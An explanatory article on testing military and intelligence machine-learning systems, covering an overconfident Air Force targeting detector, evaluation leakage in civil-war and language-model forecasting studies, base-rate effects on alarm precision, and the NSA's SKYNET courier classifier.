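Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described in 2021. The program first used a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The testers then switched to a sensor that searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its reported confidence was 90%. Simpson said this overconfidence worried him more than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

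A detector can give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training set. In a common design, the network computes a raw number for each label and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. If the raw numbers are 4.2 for "missile" and 2.0 for "background", the score for "missile" is e^4.2 / (e^4.2 + e^2.0), or 0.90. The network applies the same calculation to an unfamiliar overhead view, so the scores for the labels that the developers provided still add up to 1, and nothing in the calculation lowers a score because the scene is new.

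The calibration table below shows the problem. Simpson gave no breakdown by score, so the numbers are invented to match the reported averages. They assume 400 detections from each viewing angle, with the same distribution of scores.

| Score | Detections per view | Average score | Correct, familiar view | Correct, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 40 | 0.62 | 25 (63%) | 6 (15%) |
| 0.7–0.9 | 100 | 0.83 | 83 (83%) | 22 (22%) |
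| 0.9–1.0 | 260 | 0.97 | 252 (97%) | 72 (28%) |
| **All** | **400** | **0.90** | **360 (90%)** | **100 (25%)** |

The scores match the results almost exactly from the familiar angle, but from the new angle the expected calibration error is 0.65, the difference between 90% and 25%. A user who looked only at the scores could not tell the two situations apart, because the first three columns are identical.

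Raising the threshold would not fix this detector. Even if the user accepted only scores above 0.9, 72% of the detections from the new angle would be wrong. Recalibration could lower the scores to accurate values near 0.25, but it needs labelled images from the new angle, and a detection with about a 25% chance of being correct is still a poor basis for a strike.

The error is easy to miss in a large test. If the testers combined 3,600 detections from the familiar angle with 400 from the new one, overall accuracy would be 83.5% against an average confidence of 90%, which looks like mild overconfidence.

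### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Suppose a contract requires 85% accuracy and a supplier's detector is right 80% of the time. On a test of 100 images, the detector has about a 13% chance of getting 85 or more right by luck. If the supplier tries ten separate test sets of that size and reports the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 75%, without anyone falsifying a number. An engineer can inflate the score in a similar way by dropping a "corrupted" batch of night images after seeing a bad score, if they would have kept the batch had the score been good.

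The choice of metric can affect how good a detector appears just as much. For the launcher detector in the first section, a supplier could quote a precision of 67% or an overall accuracy of 94.5%, and the second figure would meet a contract that specifies only 85% "accuracy".

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, apply this worry to radar systems that detect small drones. In one of their two hypothetical scenarios, a start-up wins a tender with good results in both town and country, but has trained and validated its network only on fixed-wing drones. The security service has never encountered any other kind. Attackers then use a drone with rotors at a large public event, and the radar misses it.

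In the other scenario, which is military, a buyer demands at least 85% accuracy. The manufacturer reaches that figure using data collected under clear skies, and an employee has manipulated some of the data to meet the target. The buyer asks to see the research design only after the purchase, and the manufacturer refuses, citing trade secrets. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the commander responds at the wrong moment, and the base is lost.

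Both stories are thought experiments, so they don't show how common such practices are. Calling the first one "p-hacking" also stretches the term, which statisticians generally use for trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The start-up merely tested too narrowly, without meaning to deceive anyone. In both cases, though, the buyer can't tell from a single accuracy figure what the developers left out of the test.

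The proposed remedy is preregistration, in which the developer records the research design before testing, including the choice of data and its known errors, and adds any later updates. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that this has to happen early because manipulation is very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards. Preregistration would work well against the supplier with ten test sets but would help less against the start-up, because a security service that had only seen fixed-wing drones might read "fixed-wing data" in the file and find nothing wrong. Somebody has to compare the record with the threats the system could meet, as well as those it has already met.

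Some of the procedures for this already exist. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported a scheme to assess how robust and reliable such models are. According to MeriTalk, NGA has since accredited two models, one of them from Maven, and written formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" that describes a model and its performance. However, the Brennan Center notes that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing.

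### A test plan

The test plan should be written before anyone sees a result. It should list the metrics and their denominators, the threshold, the conditions to test, the pass mark for each, and the number of attempts. Someone other than the supplier should hold the test images and, where possible, label them using better evidence than the images, such as a position log or a later close-up photograph.

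Testers should then split the data by place and season. A random split would put neighbouring tiles of the same garrison into both training and testing, which is a form of evaluation leakage. With two years of images of eight garrisons, for example, the developers could train on six garrisons without their winter images, and the testers could use the other two in every season. Summer results at those two would show the effect of a new place, and winter results would show the combined effect of a new place and new weather. The testers could also test on the winter images left out of training to measure the effect of new weather alone. All copies and crops of an image have to stay on the same side of the split, as Epping and colleagues ensured for the rotated versions of their cells.

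Each condition needs its own line in the results. Here is an invented example for a detector that must find 85% of launchers.

| Condition | Launchers found | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, open ground | 182 of 200 | 91% | 86–94% |
| Snow | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Camouflage netting | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| **All** | **197 of 230** | **86%** | **81–90%** |

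The detector passes overall only because most of the test took place in good weather. A second table should give the false alarms for each condition, and a third should give the calibration.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which copes with small samples better than the familiar "plus or minus". For a share *p* among *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

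A detector that finds 12 of 20 launchers in snow could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 78%, so it is effectively tied with one that finds 14. If a detector misses none of *n* launchers, the upper limit of its miss rate is, as a rule of thumb, about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 20 launchers is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 15%, and it takes around 300 launchers without a miss to support a claim of 1%. These estimates assume independent cases. Twenty photographs of one launcher on one afternoon are much closer to one case than to twenty, and testers should count them that way.

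Finally, the system should be able to abstain, meaning it returns no answer and passes the image to a person. Requiring a minimum score is not enough, because the detector in the calibration table would still have answered 260 of its 400 cases from the new angle. The rule also has to use facts from outside the network, such as the sensor, viewing angle, snow cover and region. The system should abstain if the test report has no result for that combination of conditions or shows that the detector failed under it.

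A supplier could also abuse this by abstaining on every hard image and advertising the accuracy on the rest. The report should give the share of images the system answered and the number of real targets in the images it did not answer. The buyer also needs people to review those unanswered images. If the system abstains on 200 of 1,000 tiles and an analyst needs two minutes for each, the review takes nearly seven hours. Until an analyst has reviewed them, the map should mark those tiles as "not assessed", because a blank tile would look as if the detector had searched it and found nothing.

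## Testing a forecast without letting the outcome leak in

People who test forecasting models mostly use past wars, because they cannot collect new cases on demand, as a tester can by photographing more launchers for a detector. In a *backtest*, the tester picks a past date, gives the model only what was available then, asks for a forecast and compares it with what happened. Evaluation leakage here means that information from after that date reaches the model. Preventing it requires separating the data by time, because separating places and seasons, as in the test plan for a detector, does not keep later information out.

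### Three leaks in a table of countries and years

Conflict researchers often use a table with one row for each country and year. One column records whether a civil war began, and the others hold figures such as income, population and farm exports as a share of the economy. The researchers train a program on some of the rows and test it on the rest.

Such tables have many gaps, which researchers fill by *imputation*, using a program that estimates each missing value from the other values in the table. Suppose farm exports average 30% of the economy in the training rows with a war and 15% in those without, and a test row is missing this figure. If the researchers prepare the training and test rows together and let the imputation program use the outcome column, it will enter something near 30% when the test row is a war and near 15% when it isn't. The forecasting model then predicts the war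 using a number that was estimated from the outcome. To avoid this, researchers have to split the table first, fit the imputation program to the training rows alone and hide the test outcomes from it.

The outcome can also leak in through another column. For example, a column for a war's estimated duration is blank unless there was a war. Less obviously, a war lowers national income in the year it begins, so the previous year's figure is a fair input but the current year's is not. In a warning database, the equivalent might be a threat level that an analyst raised after the attack, overwriting the old one. A backtest needs the level that the database showed on the day of the forecast.

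The remaining leak comes from shuffling the years. Many researchers use cross-validation, in which they mix the rows, divide them into ten groups, and test on each group after training on the other nine. A model can then train on data from a war in 1992 and 1994 and "forecast" the same war in 1993. Training on the years up to a fixed date and testing only on later ones removes this problem.

### What happened to the civil war results

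Between 2016 and 2019, four papers in leading political science journals reported that complex models predicted civil war better than logistic regression. The complex models were mostly random forests and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Logistic regression, a much older method, adds up weighted variables and converts the sum into a probability.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked the code of the 12 papers, out of 124, that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models outperformed simpler ones.

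Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in the missing values in their training and test data together. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no real values there. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training table. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake by including columns that encoded the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress.

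The table gives the published and corrected scores. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each comparison shows the best logistic regression.

| Paper | Measure | Complex model, published | Logistic regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
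|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Wang's advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and the other advantages disappeared or became negligible. When Kapoor and Narayanan also stopped shuffling the years in Wang's data, the same complex model's score fell to 0.77, below the best logistic regression's 0.80. In Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's data, a rule that predicted the same outcome as the year before was right 97.5% of the time, slightly more often than the corrected complex model. The original paper had compared its models only with a rule that always predicted peace.

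The leak was available to every model, but it favoured the complex ones because the faulty imputation put the filled-in values for peaceful countries in a narrow band. A random forest can learn that values inside the band mean peace, whereas a logistic regression can only learn that the risk rises or falls as the variable grows. In a simulation with a single variable, Kapoor and Narayanan filled gaps in the data in the same faulty way, and the model's apparent accuracy rose as they deleted more of the real data.

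Three of the four papers depended on one team's imputation, so they are not four independent failures. The study also does not prove that complex models cannot forecast war, and the models it examined are now old. Its more lasting lesson is that nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers without the code. Two published critiques of the 2016 paper had missed the leak. A buyer who receives only the supplier's report on a warning system could not find such errors either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which developers must argue that the test data stayed separate, that every variable is legitimate and that the test cases resemble those the claim is about. A buyer who can't run the code would still be unable to detect a false statement on the form.

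Even a test without leakage may contain very few wars. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks in a test set of 15,744 rows. Its published AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to tell whether its model performed better than the alternatives. Nine of the 12 papers reported neither intervals nor significance tests when they compared models.

### Language models that may have read the answer

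If a language model's training text includes news from 2025, a question about a border clash in March 2025 may test its memory rather than its ability to forecast, even when the tester supplies only documents from February. Testers therefore prefer events from after the *training cutoff*, the date when the model's training text ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can still leak in.

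The outcome can leak in through the choice of questions. Suppose testers in December 2026 collect old questions of the form "Will country A attack country B before 2030?" and keep only those with a settled answer. "Yes" can be confirmed as soon as an attack happens, but "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. Every question they keep therefore has the answer "yes", and a model that always predicts an attack gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues found that a bias of this kind gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid this bias by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the day of the test.

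Writing questions afterwards from news articles creates a related bias, since news mostly reports things that happened. One question in such a set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on questions from that set. A warning office that builds its test from reports of past attacks will produce the same sort of question, such as whether a named depot will be attacked.

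Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers limit the search to pages dated before the forecast. These dates are unreliable because editors update pages without changing the date, and old articles carry new sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to pages dated before the announcement, and got a page dated January that already mentioned the prize.

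The order of search results can also leak the outcome. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned articles on American politics near the top, although the date had no such meaning until the riot at the US Capitol in 2021. One of those articles, on the workings of the Electoral College, contained no later information, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of later events. In a test about an invasion, a search for a small border town might put old articles about its bridge first because the bridge became important during the invasion.

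Filtering out pages that mention later events helps only partly. If an article said in May that an attack was unlikely and its editor corrected it in June, the filter discards the article, so the model is tested without misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have had to weigh. Searching an archive of dated copies with a simple keyword method avoids most of this, but gives poorer results. An intelligence service may find this approach easier than a university does, if its message system time-stamped every report on arrival and kept the original wording.

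A model may also know about events after its published training cutoff. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This is at most weak evidence of later knowledge, because newspapers had discussed such a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. The safe limit on a model's knowledge is its release date, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions.

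Anyone comparing a model with human forecasters also needs to check whether the model had access to the human forecasts. Many test questions come from public prediction sites, so those forecasts may be in the training text or the search results, and a model can match people by copying them. The same problem would arise if an intelligence service gave a model its analysts' assessments and then compared the model with those analysts.

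### What half a leak is worth

Even a leak that reveals only part of the answer can distort a test. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive how such a leak affects the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

Call the model's honest forecast *H*, the outcome *Y*, and the share of the leaked signal that the model extracts *w*. The leak moves the forecast part of the way from *H* to *Y*:

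*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*). If *b* is the honest squared error, (*H* − *Y*)², the measured error is

(1 − *w*)²*b*

Suppose the forecast without leakage gives an attack a 50% chance and the attack happens, so that *b* = 0.25. With *w* = 0.5, the leak raises the forecast to 75% and cuts the measured error by three quarters, to 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625. Even with *w* = 0.3, it cuts the error by 51%.

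The proportion is the same for every question, but the amount is not, as these examples with *w* = 0.5 show.

| Honest forecast of attack | What happened | Honest error | Measured error | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Attack | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 10% | Attack | 0.81 | 0.2025 | 0.6075 |
| 10% | No attack | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

Leakage therefore raises the score most on surprises that the training text covered well. These include famous surprise attacks, the cases a warning office would most like to use in a backtest.

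The formula assumes that leaked text always pulls a forecast towards the truth. To test this, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open model on the same large body of text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy received the same documents with the outcomes removed. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from zero to 64. The copies did equally well on questions with no documents. A single document lowered the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second's, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overstated the benefit on the hardest questions, where the model picked up less of the leaked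 information.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Suppose its Brier score worsens from 0.14 on the earlier events to 0.20 on the later ones. Memorised outcomes could explain the gap, but outdated background information could also produce it on its own. The training data legitimately includes facts about the period around the cutoff, such as who commands which army and which talks have stalled, and these facts go out of date.

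Zhang and Stadie showed this with five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. If those cutoffs are right, the training text could not have contained the answers. They split each set of questions by date and compared the halves, as in the usual check for leakage. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061, so the check would have falsely indicated leakage.

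Equal scores don't rule out leakage either, because leakage may be hiding weaker forecasting on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are compatible with any amount of leakage from zero up to 1 minus the measured error. For the model above, the range is 0 to 0.86. The upper end is absurd in practice, since it would require forecasts made without leakage to be always certain and always wrong. But adding more questions would not narrow the range, so the tester needs information from outside the test.

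The paper's first estimator compares the error on questions that resolved just before the cutoff date with the error on those that resolved just after it. Legitimate knowledge should change gradually from month to month, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error points to leakage. The method needs an accurate cutoff date and measures leakage only near it.

The other estimator uses a control model that cannot have read any of the answers. If the control scores 0.17 on the earlier events and 0.21 on the later ones, its gap of 0.04 must come from staleness. That leaves 0.02 of the first model's 0.06 gap as leakage, so the corrected score for the earlier events is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. This works only if both models go stale at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old and weak GPT-3.5-Turbo as a control, the estimated leakage in a much newer model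 rose to 0.055. With a control they had matched beforehand, they found no significant leakage in that model.

On the copies with planted leaks, the jump appeared at the right date but was about twice as large as the true benefit per question (0.052 against 0.024). Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the forecasts of the copy exposed to them also shifted towards "no" on later questions and became less accurate, which made the jump larger. A jump is therefore more reliable for detecting a leak than for measuring its size.

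The results for commercial models are mixed. Five models had suspicious gaps, but none showed significant leakage when compared with the matched control. A separate test compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older models in the same family had made in real time. It found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124, but had only 60 questions on one side of that date. The smallest leaks the tests could reliably detect were between 0.046 and 0.098, depending on the model, so some tests could have missed a leak as large as the one from 64 planted documents.

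### Forecasts made before the event

Recording a forecast before anyone knows the outcome avoids these problems. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that did this, run by VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project with researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. Thirteen teams had until 23 June 2024 to forecast the number of deaths in armed conflicts involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The forecasts covered either every country or squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. Because a single year contains few outbreaks, the teams also submitted backtests for 2018 to 2023, and the organisers planned to give the backtests and the forecasts roughly equal weight.

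In the data, 87% of the monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for squares were zero. A single best guess for a quiet place will therefore nearly always be zero deaths, which hides the risk that a warning is supposed to convey. PRIO, the Oslo institute that helps run the project, gives the example of a month in which 10 deaths are expected on average but there is a small chance of 1,000. The organisers therefore asked for a probability distribution over the possible numbers of deaths.

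The main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to such distributions. For every number *x*, it compares the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer with 1 if the true count was *x* or fewer, or with 0 if it was higher. It squares these differences and adds them up. A lower score is better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the true count.

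A good warning can improve this score very little. Suppose a quiet province has a 1% chance of a massacre with 100 deaths next month and otherwise will have none. A forecaster who states exactly that scores 0.01 if the month is quiet and 98.01 if the massacre happens, or 0.99 on average. A program that always forecasts zero scores 0 and 100, or 1.00 on average. The forecaster has the risk exactly right but scores only 1% better. One of the contest's secondary measures depends only on the probability given to what happened, and it penalises a flat forecast of zero far more heavily.

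The organisers supplied simple baselines for comparison. One always forecasts zero, one repeats the last observed count, and one, added later, treats a country's past 12 months as the range of possibilities for the next. Such baselines are hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS contest, where teams had to predict the change in deaths, Hegre and colleagues report that a model that always forecast "no change" beat most of the entries on common measures. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places. A few complex models did beat the baseline, and PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* calls complex models perhaps the best individual tools for the task. The average score is a poor guide to how well a model warns of conflict, because a model that always forecasts "no change" can score well without ever predicting a new war.

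Hegre and colleagues published the forecasts and rules for the 2024–25 contest before the outcomes were known, so their paper does not rank the entrants against what actually happened. An intelligence service could do the same in secret by sealing dated copies of the model, its inputs and its forecasts. The drawback is that it takes a long time to observe enough attacks to test the forecasts. If a service makes a monthly forecast for each of 50 borders, and an attack occurs on an average of 1% of them each month, a full year yields 600 forecasts and only about six attacks.

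### Language models and the war with Iran

The war with Iran offered a quicker test, because it started after the language models then available had been trained. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would follow, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They gave five models news articles from before each moment and asked for probabilities. On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models' estimates of the chance of direct American strikes on Iran were between 75% and 90%.

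The models' average score across all the questions was 0.72. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so perfect forecasts get 1 and a constant answer of 50% gets 0.5. The models did best on economic consequences (0.79) and worst on the widening of the war and on political signals (0.67 each). Unlike with the Brier score, exaggeration can improve the expected result. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the result, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning. They asked each model each question only once and reported no simple baseline, such as answering "yes" to everything.

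There are also signs of a leak. One question, set on 28 February just after the American and Israeli strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer lists Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries as past events and names Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Language models do invent facts, but these came true, so it is more likely that later text had got into the supposedly dated articles, perhaps through a news page that its editors had updated. The model put the chance of retaliation at 95% and got the best score of the five on that question. The other models' answers contain no such slip, and one answer is not enough to show how far the leak affected the average of 0.72.

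Hindsight also affected the choice of moments. The researchers picked turning points that people remembered from the war's first days, and all 42 questions concern a single crisis that became a war. A model that tends to predict escalation would do well on many of them. To learn how often it raises false alarms, testers would have to ask the same questions during other crises, record the answers before anyone knew the outcomes, and then check the answers for the crises that ended without war.

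## Working out how many alarms are true

Testing a model on crises that ended without war would give its false alarm rate. A duty officer responding to an alarm needs to know the model's precision instead, which is the chance that an alarm is true. For rare threats, precision is usually much lower than people expect.

### From error rates to precision

The launcher detector in the first section missed 10% of the launchers and flagged 5% of the empty tiles. One test tile in ten showed a launcher, so about two thirds of the alarms were true. Launchers are much rarer in a real search area. If the detector scans 100,000 tiles and 100 of them show a launcher, it finds 90. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 empty tiles, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are true.

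| Launchers in 100,000 tiles | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

True alarms fall as the number of launchers falls, but false alarms barely change from row to row because most tiles are empty in every row.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results as a formula. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

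precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The proportion of alarms that are true is the share of all tiles that are true alarms, divided by the share that are alarms of either kind, true or false. For 100 launchers, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%.

Written as odds, the rule separates the detector from the place where it works:

true alarms / false alarms = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*) / *f*

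The last factor depends only on the detector and equals 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a launcher by 18, but they started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 56. For at least half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate could be no higher than about *b*(1 − *m*), which is 0.09% here.

A reader needs to know which of these quantities a reported error rate describes before using it. The 10% error reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants, is a share of the people it flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90% and is not a false alarm rate.

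Even experts confuse the chance that a threat will trigger an alarm with the chance that an alarm signals a real threat. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, describes a well-known question about breast cancer screening. In a group of women, 1% have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a nearly 8% chance of having cancer, but 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer about ten times higher.

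### Accuracy and the ROC curve

With 100 launchers in 100,000 tiles, the detector classifies about 95% of tiles correctly, but 98% of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would again be more accurate, at 99.9%. Some testers prefer "balanced accuracy", the average of the share of launchers found and the share of empty tiles that raise no alarm. The silent detector scores only 50% on this measure, but the working detector scores 92.5% in every row of the table, including the last, so balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of alarms are false.

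Another common figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the AUC used in the civil war studies. To draw the curve, a tester moves the threshold from its highest setting to its lowest and plots the share of threats found against the false alarm rate at each setting. The area is the chance that the model ranks a random threat above a random harmless case. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether threats are one case in ten or one in a million. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to such metrics, therefore says the area can be deceptive when threats are rare, since a large number of false alarms can still be a small share of the harmless cases.

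Suppose a system's scores for threats and for harmless cases follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. If the alarm threshold is set so that the system misses 10% of threats, it also flags 2.2% of harmless cases. Among a million cases that include 100 threats, it raises 90 true alarms and about 22,300 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.4%. If users accept missing half the threats, a higher threshold gives 50 true alarms and about 500 false ones, a precision of 9%. The area is 0.99 at either threshold, and most users would find both precisions low.

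Medical researchers have measured the same problem in a public contest. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 teams that trained programs to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set held 23,176 images without cancer and 3,232 with it, about seven to one, but the organisers expected about 100 to one in routine check-ups. To match that ratio, they kept all the cancer-free images and repeatedly drew small samples of the cancer images. They then measured precision at the threshold where a program found 90% of the cancers. Several programs separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most of them still had low precision.

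For a program that finds 90% of the cancers with a false alarm rate of 5%, the correction would lower precision from 72% on the test set as collected to 15% at 100 to 1. An army that tests a detector on a collection rich in launchers can make the same correction by resampling or by putting the expected base rate into Bayes' rule.

Testers often recommend instead the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of threats found. The curve does reflect how rare threats are, but the area under it is still an average over thresholds that operators might never use. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this area is not generally the better measure for comparing models on rare events, and that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In a warning system, that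 could mean favouring better forecasts for an active front over better forecasts for quiet borders, where a warning would be more valuable. Precision avoids both problems when it is measured at the threshold in use and with the base rate expected in the field.

Conflict forecasting has the same weakness. According to *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025), one prominent statistical approach identifies well under half of conflicts, and its overall performance mostly reflects how rare conflict is.

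### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The best-documented intelligence example comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In 2012 its researchers were trying to find couriers carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. Their slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), are dated 5 June 2012. The Intercept (2015) published them from the files leaked by Edward Snowden.

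SKYNET used records of calls and locations, but not what was said in the calls. For each phone, the researchers calculated about 80 features, such as how often it travelled and how many calls it received. They had seven phone identities of known couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's ID. They held out each of the seven in turn, trained a program to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how high it scored the one held out. They used 100,000 random phones and assumed all of them were harmless.

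Their first program averaged the known couriers' features and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. At a miss rate of 50%, its false alarm rate was 20% with all the features and 43% with only those for outgoing activity, which is little better than the 50% that random scores would give. A random forest cut the false alarm rate to 0.18% at the same miss rate. The researchers then added training phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008%, with half the couriers still missed.

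The researchers ran their programs on about 55 million phones. The slides give no estimate of how many belonged to couriers, so the table is based on an assumed 100 couriers, with 1,000 as an alternative.

| | First random forest | With extra training phones |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False alarms among 55 million phones | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| True alarms, if there are 100 couriers | 50 | 50 |
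| Precision, if there are 100 couriers | 0.05% (1 in 1,981) | 1.1% (1 in 89) |
| Precision, if there are 1,000 couriers | 0.5% | 10% |

With 100 couriers, the better program is right about 99.992% of phones and wrong about 99% of the phones it flags.

In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, an Ars Technica investigation, Grothoff and Porup (2016) estimate that the better program might misclassify 15,000 people. They multiplied the 0.008% false alarm rate by Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million. But the NSA scored phones, and only 55 million of them, so the slides imply 4,400 false alarms.

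### What so small a test can establish

The slides do not explain how the researchers arrived at 50%, since a program can find three or four of seven couriers but not exactly half. If it found four, Wilson's formula puts the true share of couriers it would find between 25% and 84%. The courier with the middle score also determines the threshold, so slightly different phone use by one courier could have changed the reported false alarm rate considerably.

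The false alarm rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight phones out of 100,000. By the same formula, the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 16 in 100,000, which would mean about 2,200 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones. With 100 couriers, the precision is 0.3% if the false alarm rate is at the high end of its range and the detection rate is at the low end, and 3.6% if the reverse is true. The earlier figure of 0.18% is less sensitive to chance because it rests on about 180 phones, but it has the same problem of relying on only seven couriers.

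These ranges are also valid only if the seven phones were a fair sample of all couriers. The phones came from one organisation, and the slides show that they tended to group together when the researchers sorted phones by behaviour. Six of them could therefore help to find the seventh but be less useful for finding a courier who worked differently.

Adding the extra training phones improved the false alarm rate but worsened another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages 1 divided by each missing courier's place in the ranking, so higher is better. With seven couriers, one in second place and six far down the list would give about 1/14. Seven cases are too few to tell which result would hold up.

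The assumption that the random phones were all harmless is reasonable if couriers are rare. With 100 couriers among 55 million phones, a sample of 100,000 would contain 0.2 couriers on average. With 10,000 couriers, it would contain about 18, and a program that found half of them would flag nine, so all eight "false alarms" could have been couriers.

### The objections to SKYNET and the reply

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. The slides show that the program was never trained on the courier it had to find, but they do not show whether the random phones used for testing were also kept out of training. A random forest that has learned that a particular phone is harmless will tend to give that phone a low score. If the researchers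 counted false alarms on the same 100,000 phones they used in training, the false alarm rates of 0.18% and 0.008% are both too low because of evaluation leakage.

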